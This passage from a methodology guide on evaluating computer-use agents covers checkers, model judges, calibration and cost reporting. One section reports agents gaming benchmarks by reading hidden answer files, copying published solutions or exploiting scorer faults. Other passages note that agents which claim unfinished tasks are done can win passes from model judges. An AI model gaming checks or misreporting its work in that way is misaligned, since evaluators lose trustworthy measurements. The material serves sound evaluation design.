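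WorkArena's checks of database fields had no errors in 24 runs. This suggests that the method works well, but with so few runs the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%.

The labels involved some guesswork. GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet independently reviewed all 150 runs. They disagreed on the verdict in only 11, but in another 63 they disagreed on why the agent had failed. Two groups of people then labelled those 74 runs and 30 others on which the models had agreed, without seeing the models' labels or each other's. A majority vote settled any differences between the two groups. Only the two models reviewed the remaining 46 runs.

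On the 104 runs that everyone labelled, the share of wrong benchmark verdicts was 7.7% according to Claude, 13.5% according to GPT-5.5 and one group of people, and 20.2% according to the other group. The overall figure of 15.3% therefore depends on who does the labelling, and its confidence interval doesn't reflect that. Both models also found fewer wrong rejections without screenshots, with GPT-5.5 finding eight instead of 14 and Claude six instead of ten.

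The audit left out recorded successes, so it can't be used to estimate specificity. It isn't enough to calculate sensitivity either, because that also depends on how many runs passed. Suppose an agent completed 300 runs and 10.7% of its recorded failures were really successes. If the checker passed 60 runs, all correctly, it missed about 26 of 86 successes, a sensitivity of 70%. If it passed 240, all correctly, it missed about six of 246, a sensitivity of 97%.

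### Passing without doing the task

Wrong passes are harder to notice, because few developers investigate a success. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, looked for them in 2,385 records from 15 agent benchmarks, mostly for programming and research tasks. For each record, they checked whether the benchmark left a shortcut open, whether the agent used it, and whether the resulting work earned credit. An agent might find the published solution online, read a hidden answer file or exploit a fault in the scoring program, and in one case an empty submission got full marks.

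In five cases where scores with and without the shortcut could be compared, the shortcut added between 0.45 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. These were selected examples, so they show how large the effect can be but not how common it is. They were not GUI tasks, but a GUI checker can have the same weakness. If it checks only that a file called "report.pdf" exists, an agent can pass by saving a blank page under that name.

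Before the evaluation, the evaluator should test each checker on results whose correct verdict is known. The checker should pass several valid solutions reached in different ways. It should fail the untouched starting state and a few plausible mistakes, such as an empty file or a form that the agent filled in but never submitted. If the instruction prescribes a method, the checker should also fail a correct result obtained in another way.

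### How a model judge works

A model judge doesn't need a custom program for each task, so an evaluator can use it even when the outcome isn't stored anywhere accessible. The main difficulty is the length of the record. Like a human grader, a judge needs more than the final screenshot, but 100 screenshots at once can be more than a model handles well.

WebJudge, which Xue and colleagues built for Online-Mind2Web, works in three stages. Take the task "find the cheapest two-bedroom flat under $2,500 that allows dogs":

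1. **Key points.** A model lists the requirements in the instruction: two bedrooms, a price under $2,500, dogs allowed, and the cheapest such flat.
2. **Key screenshots.** The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those at or above a set threshold, such as the one that shows the price filter.
3. **Verdict.** The model receives the instruction, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and decides whether the run succeeded.

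WebJudge does not use the agent's closing message. In 2025, its verdicts with OpenAI's o4-mini matched those of human graders on 85.7% of runs. The agent success rates it calculated differed from theirs by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

We can work out its sensitivity and specificity from the published figures. For Claude Computer Use 3.7, for instance, WebJudge disagreed with people on 53 of 300 runs and passed 27 fewer runs than they did. It must therefore have wrongly rejected 40 runs and wrongly passed 13. The same calculation for all six agents gives these results, in percent:

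| Agent | Success rate (people) | Success rate (WebJudge) | Agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3 | 58.3 | 83.7 | 84 | 83 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3 | 47.3 | 82.3 | 76 | 90 |
| SeeAct | 30.7 | 30.0 | 85.3 | 75 | 90 |
| Browser Use | 30.0 | 26.0 | 89.3 | 76 | 95 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0 | 24.0 | 87.0 | 69 | 94 |
| Agent-E | 28.0 | 27.0 | 86.3 | 74 | 91 |

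WebJudge got 44 of its 300 verdicts on SeeAct wrong, but its overall score for SeeAct is almost exactly right because the 23 wrong rejections and 21 wrong passes nearly cancel out. Its errors don't cancel out for the two strongest agents, Operator and Claude 3.7. WebJudge was stricter with Claude 3.7, which widened Operator's lead from 5 points to 11. A judge can distort the comparison between two agents even if it agrees with people about equally often on both.

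### What newer tests found

Long runs remain difficult to judge. *GUIDE* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 932 runs from an online shopping platform. WebJudge was right on 92.9% of runs with fewer than ten steps but on only 75.0% of those with 50 to 80. This matters when comparing agents, because an agent that takes longer routes will get less accurate verdicts.

Their own judge first divides a run into subtasks, such as finding an order and changing its address. It assesses each subtask separately, and a final model call combines these assessments into one verdict. The judge's accuracy stayed between 93% and 98% at every length. When Zhai and colleagues replaced the final call with a rule that failed any run with an imperfect subtask, sensitivity fell from 93.6% to 69.3%, because the rule also failed runs in which the agent had made a mistake and recovered.

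The other common problem is that judges treat what the agent writes as true. None of the 12 model judges in *AgentRewardBench* reached a *precision* of 70%, which means that more than 30% of the runs each one passed were failures. In one of these runs, a user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put it in the basket and stopped, but the judge wrongly described it as purchased. Since then, precision on the same collection has risen to 82.0% for WebJudge with o4-mini and 89.2% for the subtask method.

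Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, ran the broadest test so far, with 27 models judging 1,019 new runs on websites, phones, Windows and Linux. Three people had labelled each run, and two senior reviewers settled the cases on which they disagreed. These are the results for five of the models, in percent:

| Judge | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7 | 91.1 | 88.9 |
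| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7 | 97.5 | 80.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.4 | 86.8 | 87.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 | 80.9 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4 | 99.8 | 46.3 |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate of the 27 judges. Across all judges, wrong passes outnumbered wrong rejections three to one. Every judge's most common mistake was to accept an unfinished task, often because the agent had reported that it was done. On 284 particularly difficult runs, 70% of which were failures, Claude Opus 4.8 was right 69.7% of the time, about the same accuracy as a judge that marked every run as a failure.

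The judges relied on text far more than on images. They normally received the last five screenshots along with the agent's actions and reasoning. Changing the number of screenshots hardly affected accuracy, but removing all the text lowered it by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. An agent that describes its work confidently may therefore get more undeserved passes than one that says little. The evaluator can reduce this risk by removing the agent's reasoning but keeping its actions. This lowered these judges' accuracy by just 1.8 points.

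A judge's verdict can also vary by chance. When Sun and colleagues had the same model judge the same runs again at a temperature of 0.7, it changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts, which would be 36 to 54 of the 600 runs by A and B. Total scores stayed fairly stable because many of the changes cancelled out, but the verdict on any one run is less reliable.

Newer models may be better judges, but a higher average accuracy wouldn't show whether a judge treats A and B alike.

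### Eleven judges on the same runs

Browser Use, a company that sells browser agents, tested how much a score depends on the judge. *The Benchmark Behind the Benchmark*, by its co-founder Zunic, describes giving the same 104 finished runs to 11 model judges. The strictest judge passed 62.5% of them and the most lenient passed 83.7%. The judges unanimously passed 48 runs and unanimously failed nine, but they disagreed on the other 47.

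One disputed task asked for the follower count of a top contributor to a recommended "space" on a website. The page of recommended spaces required a login, so the agent used a public space instead and correctly reported 227 followers. Five judges passed the run and six failed it. They had the same evidence, but the task didn't specify whether a substitute was acceptable.

Zunic's solution is to ask the judge for a score from 0 to 100 based on how much of the requested result the agent delivered. If the pass mark is 50, a borderline run that scores 52 one day and 48 the next goes from pass to fail, even though the judge's assessment has barely changed. When the same judge scored the same trajectories four times, the pass rate varied by 20 points but the average score by only half a point.

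But an average score includes partial credit, so it doesn't show how many tasks the agent finished. A user who cares about finished tasks still needs a pass mark, which brings back the instability. The evaluator could report both the average score and the pass rate, and ask people to grade the runs that score close to the pass mark.

Zunic also recommends running the judge three times and taking the median score. If the scores are 96, 98 and 10, the average is 68 but the median is 96, so one outlier has little effect. However, the outlier is sometimes right, for example when only that run detects that the agent set a filter to $20,000 instead of $2,000.

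Browser Use tried to catch such cases by sending widely differing scores to a fourth model, which read all three explanations and decided which was right. This made the final results less stable, because the fourth model's answers varied from day to day, while the median had been fairly steady. The company went back to the median and accepted that it would miss some real faults.

By Zunic's own account, this makes a judge "consistent, not correct". A judge that gave every run a score of 50 would be perfectly consistent. Suppose each judge's error consists of a part that all judges share and an independent random part. Averaging k judges then gives

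expected squared error = (shared error)² + random variance / k.

The median has a similar effect. Adding judges reduces random error, but it can't correct a mistake they all make. Sun and colleagues found that strong judges tend to fail on the same runs, so a majority vote of the top three was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone. At least one judge in the full pool was right on 99% of the runs, but voting couldn't show which one.

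### Correcting the score with a hand-graded sample

An imperfect judge is still usable if the evaluator knows how often it passes failed runs and how often it fails successful ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating these rates from a *calibration set*, a sample of cases that both people and the judge have assessed. The same method works for checker programs.

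For agents A and B, the evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. For each agent, pick one of the three runs of every task at random. This gives 200 runs, including both passes and failures.
2. Have people grade these runs with the procedure for two graders and a tie-breaker. At five minutes per run, this takes about 35 hours.
3. Calculate sensitivity and specificity separately for each agent.
4. Use them to correct the agent's success rate over all 300 runs.
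5. Calculate a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the sample.

The graders must not see the automatic verdicts, because labels given after reading a verifier's reasoning partly reflect its verdict and can't serve as an independent test of it. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures how often people change their labels after reading that reasoning.

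The correction follows from how the observed pass rate comes about. It includes the true successes that the checker recognises and the true failures that it wrongly passes:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

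Suppose the checker for A and B has a specificity of 95% for both agents. It recognises 95% of B's successes but only 80% of A's, perhaps because A more often reaches the goal by an unusual route. The observed rates are then

A: 0.80 × 0.68 + 0.05 × 0.32 = 56.0%

B: 0.95 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 63.5%.

The checker puts B ahead by 7.5 points, although A is really three points better. The correction restores both scores:

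A: (0.560 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.51 / 0.75 = 68%

B: (0.635 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.585 / 0.90 = 65%.

Calculating one sensitivity for both agents together would save work, but in this example it would still leave them in the wrong order. The shared sensitivity would be about 87%, and the corrected scores would be 62% for A and 71% for B. B's false lead would grow from 7.5 points to 9.1.

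*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two language models on multiple-choice questions, using other models as judges. In biology, a correction that assumed the same judge error rates for both models favored the wrong one with high confidence. Fiedler recommends first checking the correction's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, for each model. With one judge, it was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's, which was too different for a shared correction.

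The denominator also shows whether a correction is worth attempting. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes successes and failures equally often. When it is close to 0, dividing by it magnifies every error in the estimates and can produce success rates below 0% or above 100%, so the evaluator needs a better judge.

### How uncertain the corrected score is

Sensitivity and specificity are estimated from a sample, so they are uncertain too. In *ANCHOR* (2026), people graded 100 runs and agreed with an automatic verifier on 87, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 79.0% to 92.2% for agreement. Sensitivity is even less certain when only some of the sampled runs are successes, because it is estimated from those runs alone.

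Let θ be the true success rate, and let the sample contain m₁ true successes and m₀ true failures. The calibration sample then adds roughly this much to the squared standard error of the corrected score:

[θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁ + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)².

With 100 graded runs per agent, the standard error is about 4.7 points for A, 2.4 for B and 5.3 for the difference between them. (It is somewhat lower if the evaluator only wants to know about these 300 runs, since people have already graded a third of them.) The true gap is three points, so the correction restores the right order on average but could easily give the wrong one with a sample of this size.

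An evaluator can calculate the interval by bootstrapping over tasks, keeping each task's automatic and human verdicts together and recalculating sensitivity and specificity for each resample. Holding sensitivity fixed at 80% would make the interval much too narrow.

Fiedler also describes a method that copes better with weak judges, called PPI++. It starts from the success rate that people found in the sample, and adjusts it for how the other runs differ from the sample according to the judge:

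true rate ≈ human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate in other runs − judge's rate in sample).

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. For a useless judge it is close to zero, which leaves the human result almost unchanged. Suppose people pass 70 of A's 100 sampled runs, and the judge passes 58 of the same 100 and 110 of the other 200 (55%). With λ = 1, the estimate is 70% + (55% − 58%) = 67%.

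Both methods assume a random sample. If the evaluator grades every recorded failure but only one in ten recorded successes, each graded success must count ten times. Grading only the failures, as in the 150-run audit, can correct wrong rejections but leaves all the wrong passes in the score.

### Which method to use

A checking program is the best choice when the result has a definite form, such as a database entry, a setting or a number, and the evaluator can list all the acceptable outcomes. It's also the easiest method for others to repeat. The evaluator should still have people grade some runs from each agent, because a new agent may find a valid solution that nobody anticipated.

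A model judge is better suited to open-ended results and large numbers of runs, for example when a developer tests a new version every day. It can reliably detect large differences. To compare two agents, the evaluator should fix the judge's model, instructions and settings in advance, give it the same kinds of evidence for both agents, and calibrate it separately for each agent. If the judge is built on the same model as one of the agents, calibration can also show whether it favours that agent.

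People should judge the outcomes when the gap between agents is small, when the runs are long or when wrongly passing a run would have serious consequences. Hand-grading a sample leaves a calibration error of 5.3 points, which is too large to confirm a three-point difference between A and B. Reducing that error to one point would require about 28 times as many graded runs, far more than the 600 that exist, so it makes more sense to grade all 600 by hand.

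Many evaluations combine these methods. *MemU-Bench* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a checker for everything that can be verified from an app's database. If the agent had to write a message, the checker verifies fields such as the time, and a model judges only the wording. For the few tasks where the database is inaccessible, a model judges the screenshots and actions. Using the checker where possible gives the model less to read and fewer chances to make mistakes.

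Another option is to let people decide only the doubtful cases. In the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report*, several model judges must all agree on a verdict. Otherwise, people decide, and the team uses their decisions to improve the judging rules. This saves a lot of work, but people should also check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, as they would with human graders.

For A and B, people grade all 600 runs, and a checker can help them find mistakes. If both graders give the same verdict and the checker's differs, the third grader reviews the run, whether the first two passed or failed it. This would catch an unsaved calendar change that both graders had missed.

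## Reporting time, tokens and money alongside success

Suppose agent A costs $0.60 per run on average and succeeds in 68% of runs, while agent B costs $0.20 and succeeds in 65%. A reader who sees only the success rates won't know that A costs three times as much, or that the extra spending alone may explain its higher success rate.

### Why a success rate needs a price

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) made the original case for comparing agents at a known cost. They pointed out that developers can raise an agent's score by calling a model more often. AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, solved almost no problems on the first try, but over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million.

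Kapoor and colleagues then compared three published programming agents with much simpler strategies on HumanEval's 164 problems. The agents used elaborate methods, such as debugging their code or reflecting on why it had failed. One simple strategy, "warming", asks the same model up to five times, raising the temperature slightly each time, until the code passes the example tests that come with the problem. Another, "escalation", starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

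Warming was about as accurate as the best of the three elaborate agents. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Elaborate methods may still help on harder problems. But the papers that introduced these agents reported accuracy without comparing them to such simple strategies, so readers couldn't tell whether the gains came from the methods or from the extra model calls.

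GUI tasks rarely come with tests that an agent can use to decide when to stop retrying. A GUI agent can still use more tokens in other ways, such as by reasoning for longer or drafting several plans at every step and discarding most of them.

### What to log for each run

A monthly bill doesn't show what each run cost, so the harness should log these items as it goes:

| What to log | Why it matters |
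|---|---|
| Input tokens | They include the instruction, the screenshots and the history |
| Cached input tokens | Providers usually charge less for input they have recently processed |
| Output and reasoning tokens | They usually cost several times as much as input tokens |
| Calls to helper models | An agent may use separate models to plan, check its work or find coordinates |
| Retries | The provider may charge for a response that the harness couldn't use |
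| Price list and date | Prices change |
| Type and hourly price of the machine | Slow agents occupy it for longer |
| Model time and environment time | They show whether the model or the computer caused a delay |

Reasoning tokens are those a model generates while working out what to do. Some providers include them in the output total and others list them separately, so an evaluator can easily count them twice or leave them out. Aggarwal and colleagues count every generated token once per response, whatever its type.

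Helper models can account for most of an agent's model calls. Abhyankar and colleagues analysed GTA1, a desktop agent that requests four suggestions from a planning model at every step. If a suggestion is unusable, the harness retries, with up to three attempts per suggestion. A judging model then selects one suggestion, and a small third model finds where to click. Each step can therefore involve 4 to 12 planning calls before the judging call.

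On 39 OSWorld tasks, the planning model accounted for more than 80% of the model costs and the coordinate finder for less than 1%. Output tokens were only about a tenth of the planning model's tokens but nearly a third of its cost. A log with only the number of steps or the total number of tokens would not show either breakdown.

Detailed logs also let readers check reported costs. Abhyankar and colleagues give an average cost of $2.43 per task, but the amounts they list for the three models add up to about $307 for the 39 tasks, or almost $8 per task. The two figures may cover different sets of runs, but a reader who had only the average wouldn't see the discrepancy.

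### Which costs belong to the agent

The agent's cost should include everything that a user would have to pay for, and nothing that exists only because of the test:

| Expense | Where to report it |
|---|---|
| Model calls, including discarded plans and repeated requests | Agent |
| A rented machine, if users would need one too | Agent, on a separate line |
| Preparing tasks and resetting the machine | Evaluation |
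| Checkers, model judges and graders | Evaluation |
| Reruns after infrastructure failures | Evaluation |
| Tuning the harness | Development |

A judging model that helps the agent choose its next action, as in GTA1, counts towards the agent's cost because users would pay for it too.

Adding the cost of grading to the cost of running the agents can hide a large difference between them. The 600 runs by A and B cost $240. Grading them takes 104 hours, which at $30 an hour costs $3,120, or $5.20 per run. With grading included, A would cost $5.80 per run instead of $0.60, and B would cost $5.40 instead of $0.20, so A would look only 7% more expensive than B instead of three times as expensive.

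Development costs are separate from the cost of running each task because the developer pays them only once. In the 2024 paper, Kapoor and colleagues searched for cheaper prompts for a system that finds Wikipedia articles. With GPT-3.5, the new prompts cut the cost of each task by 53% at similar accuracy. The savings covered the cost of the search after about 1,350 tasks, so it would not be worthwhile for a company with only 100.

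### Why long runs cost so much

Most harnesses resend the history at every step, so a typical prompt at step 10 contains the current screenshot and the nine before it. *ReVision* (Abaskohi, He et al., 2026) notes that each screenshot takes up many tokens, so token use climbs rapidly as a run gets longer.

If each screenshot takes s tokens, a run of n steps sends

screenshot tokens = s × (1 + 2 + … + n) = s × n(n + 1) / 2.

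Suppose a screenshot takes 1,500 tokens and a million input tokens cost $2. The last column assumes that the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for screenshots it has already processed:

| Steps | Screenshots sent | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | $0.17 | $0.04 |
| 20 | 210 | $0.63 | $0.12 |
| 40 | 820 | $2.46 | $0.35 |

Going from 20 steps to 40 makes the screenshots almost four times as expensive without caching, and three times as expensive with it.

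A harness that keeps only the three latest screenshots avoids this growth. Over 40 steps it sends 117 screenshots, which cost $0.35 even without caching, and each further step sends three more. But the agent may lose information from earlier screenshots. Dropping them can also reduce the caching discount, which usually applies only while the beginning of the prompt stays the same.

At low reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra averaged 5.9 batches of actions and $0.53 per task on OSWorld, but 42.6 batches and $6.34 on OSWorld 2.0, according to Aggarwal and colleagues. The number of batches rose about sevenfold and the cost twelvefold. The model generated only 6.5 times as many tokens, so the rest of the cost increase most likely came from the longer history in each prompt.

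Screenshots can account for most of the cost of short runs too. In the smartphone study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o received either a text description of the screen or the same text with a screenshot. Adding screenshots raised the average cost of a successful run from 9 cents to $2.46, and the number of successes from 20 to 24 out of 75.

### Why tokens and dollars are both necessary

Token counts alone aren't a fair way to compare models. Each model family has its own *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens, so the same sentence can be 20 tokens for one model and 25 for another. Models also convert images into tokens in different ways.

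The price of a token varies far more. In September 2025, a million output tokens cost $75 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.40 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. These prices come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a much larger follow-up to the 2024 paper.

Dollar figures go out of date. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. If the price of agent A's model fell by as much, and model calls were A's only cost, a run by A would cost $0.12 instead of $0.60, and A would be cheaper than B. The 2024 paper therefore recommends publishing the number of input and output tokens alongside the cost, so that readers can recalculate the cost at current prices without repeating the runs.

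Hosting companies charge different prices for the same open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and some serve a compressed version that may perform worse. An evaluator who uses one of these companies should name it and the version of the model it served.

The cost of running a model on the evaluator's own hardware depends on how busy the hardware is. If a graphics processor costs $2 an hour and a run takes three minutes, the run costs 10 cents when the agent has the processor to itself, but 1 cent when ten agents share it without slowing each other down. *Mint-Agent* (2026) avoids this problem by pricing its two models for financial questions at the public rates for the Qwen models they are based on. This makes the results easy to compare, but the costs are estimates of what a hosting company might charge rather than amounts anyone paid.

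Other stand-ins for cost can mislead buyers. Mistral once promoted Mixtral 8x7B with a chart of *active parameters*, the parameters a model uses for each token. By that measure, it looked about as cheap as Llama 2 13B, but one hosting company charged twice as much for it.

### Failed runs and the cost of a success

The average cost has to include failed runs, because users pay for those too. In the smartphone study, Zhang and colleagues averaged time and cost over successful runs only. For GPT-4o with screenshots, their total of $59 covers 24 runs and leaves out the other 51.

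Leaving out failed runs usually makes an agent look cheaper than it is, because they tend to be longer. In one failed run, GTA1 was asked to make Bing the default search engine but kept clicking near the browser's tabs instead of in the settings. The loop cost $8.47 and took 27 minutes.

A simple way to include failures is to calculate

cost per success = total cost of all runs / number of successes = average cost per run / success rate.

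For A this is 0.60 / 0.68, or $0.88, and for B it is 0.20 / 0.65, or $0.31.

Total spending divided by the number of successes can be much higher than the average cost of a successful run. For the desktop agent that Kumar and colleagues tested, failures made up a fifth of the runs but almost half of the spending, which raised the cost per success from 9 cents to about 17.

### Timing an agent

Aggarwal and colleagues time each run from when the agent receives the instruction until it finishes or reaches its limit. They exclude the time spent preparing the machine, loading the agent and checking the result. Their software records how long the environment takes to carry out actions and return screenshots, and counts the rest as agent time. It also lists the pauses the agent requested, since those would otherwise make the computer look slow.

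All their results in this section come from 50 selected OSWorld tasks and 52 selected OSWorld 2.0 tasks, and the scores include partial credit. These subsets are meant to reproduce the agents' scores on the larger sets, not their speed. In a test of the selection method, average times on 50 OSWorld tasks differed by about 31 seconds from those on 295.

One might expect an agent to be fastest when it reasons least, but Gemini 3 Flash Preview was slowest at its lowest setting:

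| Reasoning effort | Score | Time per task | Cost per task | Model calls | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 33.6% | 492 s | $1.40 | 56 | 1,598 |
| Medium | 57.6% | 268 s | $0.59 | 33 | 4,125 |
| High | 59.6% | 337 s | $0.81 | 38 | 5,167 |

At low effort, the agent kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter text in a spreadsheet with key combinations. It generated fewer tokens in total, but the extra calls more than offset the savings.

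The best reasoning effort for short tasks can be a poor choice for long ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% on OSWorld at both low and medium effort, but medium effort took twice as long and cost twice as much. On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, moving from low to medium effort raised its score from 35.3% to 59.9%.

A faster environment can also make an agent take longer to finish a task. Aggarwal and colleagues built a version of their system that returns a screenshot within 28 milliseconds of an action, instead of the usual two to three seconds. They ran GPT-6 Astra five times with each version, at low reasoning effort, and scores hardly differed. The faster version cut the environment's time per task, excluding pauses the agent requested, from 12.7 seconds to 0.3, but total time per task rose from 89.5 seconds to 99.0 and the cost rose from $0.53 to $0.91.

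The usual delay before a screenshot gives programs time to respond. Without it, screenshots sometimes arrived before the program had reacted, and the average number of action batches rose from 5.9 to 8.2. In one run, the agent opened the "Save As" window, received a screenshot that didn't show it, and asked for another almost six seconds later. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that current models have not learned to work without the delay.

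Batching actions usually saves time. At the "xhigh" setting, its highest in these tests, GPT-6 Astra took 127 seconds per task when it could send several actions at once and 183 seconds when it had to look at a new screenshot after each one. It scored 91.6% both ways. Letting the open-weight model Kimi K3 make several tool calls at once saved time at its low and maximum reasoning settings, but at high effort it increased the time from 305 seconds to 358.

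Some differences in speed come from the providers' servers. Claude Opus 5 at low effort took 86 seconds per task, slightly less than GPT-6 Astra's 90, although it generated more tokens. When Aggarwal and colleagues recalculated the times as if both models produced 100 tokens per second, Astra was faster. A user today would care about the measured times, while a developer may learn more from the number of tokens.

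Kapoor and colleagues warn that running hundreds of machines in parallel may have distorted their leaderboard's timings. An evaluator can run the main comparison in parallel and time a smaller sample separately.

### The Pareto frontier

With several agents, a chart of success against cost shows which ones are worth considering. An agent is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other agent is both better and cheaper. In a tie on one measure, the agent that does better on the other stays on the frontier. These are six of the configurations that Aggarwal and colleagues tested on OSWorld:

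| Agent and reasoning effort | Score | Cost per task | Time per task | On the cost frontier? | On the time frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 61.8% | $0.011 | 73.6 s | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 81.6% | $0.029 | 160.5 s | Yes | No |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | $0.108 | 127.1 s | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6% | $0.390 | 85.9 s | No | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% | $0.531 | 89.5 s | No | Yes |
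| GPT-6 Astra, xhigh | 91.6% | $0.708 | 126.8 s | No | Yes |

Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra at xhigh have the same score, but Astra costs more than six times as much. Someone who cares only about success and cost has no reason to choose Astra at xhigh, but someone who needs quick results might choose Astra at low effort, which is about 38 seconds faster than Gemini.

Small differences shouldn't decide which agents are on the frontier. Gemini misses the time frontier by 0.3 seconds, but Astra's average time at low effort typically varied by about two seconds between repeated runs. The 2024 paper counts an agent as beaten only if another is significantly better on both measures. Testing on a subset of tasks also adds uncertainty. Among nine configurations, subsets of 50 tasks identified two of the three on the time frontier for the larger set.

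The frontier also depends on the tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort scored 35.3% at $1.88 per task. GPT-6 Astra scored 75.0% at high effort for $7.39 and 76.9% at xhigh for $8.18. No cheaper agent came close to those scores, so the company with long tasks may have to pay for Astra even though the one with short tasks doesn't.

In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and colleagues compared the accuracy and cost of nine models on nine benchmarks for programming, science, customer service and web tasks, using 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on a benchmark's accuracy-cost frontier. The most expensive model was on the frontier for only one benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest, was on it for seven, sometimes because of its low price rather than high accuracy.

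Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when cost was measured in tokens, but for only one when it was measured in dollars. The model used tokens fairly efficiently, but each token was expensive.

The widest cost gap between browser agents was on Online-Mind2Web. The SeeAct harness with GPT-5 succeeded on 42.3% of tasks for $171 in total, while Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 40.0% for $1,577. Both the harness and the model differed, so it is unclear from this comparison which caused the ninefold difference in cost. The team didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on these tasks, because it expected the test to cost about $20,000.

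The website for Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard now covers 26,597 runs, but the team has stopped adding new models while it studies how reliable agents are. Its prices and rankings are useful as evidence about the method, but they are no longer being updated with new models, so a buyer in late 2026 needs newer figures.

### The objection that prices fall

One could object that cost is a temporary problem. If an agent can do a difficult job for $50 today, a later one may do it for $1, so researchers should find out what agents can do and let competition lower the price. Results on the leaderboard partly support this. On a test of reproducing published research, an agent with Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on 51.1% of tasks for $412, while a later one with Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 77.8% for $87, although it also used a different harness.

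Kapoor and colleagues anticipated part of this objection in 2024 by distinguishing scientists who want to understand what makes a model better from developers who need to choose one for a product. They agree that dollar prices are a poor measure for scientists, because prices change over time and favour companies that can run models cheaply at scale. Scientists can instead compare models trained with the same amount of computing power. Developers have to pay the current price, so their comparisons should include cost and be updated when prices change.

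Their other argument applies even when money doesn't matter. If one agent used ten times as many model calls as another, its higher score may come from the extra attempts, however cheap the tokens are. The most capable agent is still worth testing at any price, as long as the evaluator reports how much it spent and, ideally, how well a simpler agent does with the same budget.

### What agent B can do with A's budget

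A and B are both on the frontier because A has the higher success rate and B costs less. But A's three-point lead could easily be due to chance. If B actually succeeds as often as A, then A is not on the frontier.

One run of A costs $0.60, the same as three runs of B. At least one of B's three attempts succeeds on 69% of the tasks (the pass@3 figure given earlier), slightly more than A's 68% with one attempt. But 69% is an upper limit, which B reaches only if the successful attempt can always be identified. A user who picks one of the three at random succeeds 65% of the time, the same as with a single run of B, and pays three times as much.

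If a reliable checker inspects each attempt and B stops after its first success, B needs an average of 1.67 attempts per task, which cost $0.33. An even better option is the escalation strategy from the 2024 paper, with B going first and A taking over when B fails. Combining each of B's runs with each of A's runs on the same task gives a success rate of about 75%. Since A has to step in 35% of the time, the average cost is

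0.20 + 0.35 × 0.60 = $0.41,

so the combination solves more tasks than A alone and costs less. Both strategies work only for tasks where a failed attempt can be undone.

The savings can disappear if a person has to check each attempt. If each check takes a minute and the checker is paid $30 an hour, every attempt costs $0.50 more. One run by A then costs $1.10 per task. Repeated attempts by B cost 1.67 × $0.70, or $1.17, so B is no longer cheaper for almost the same success rate.

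Cost per success also leaves out the cost of handling failures. If an employee has to finish each failed task by hand at a cost of F, the expected cost per task is 0.60 + 0.32F with one run by A and 0.20 + 0.35F with one run by B. A is therefore worth its higher price only if F is above about $13.33 and its three-point lead is real.
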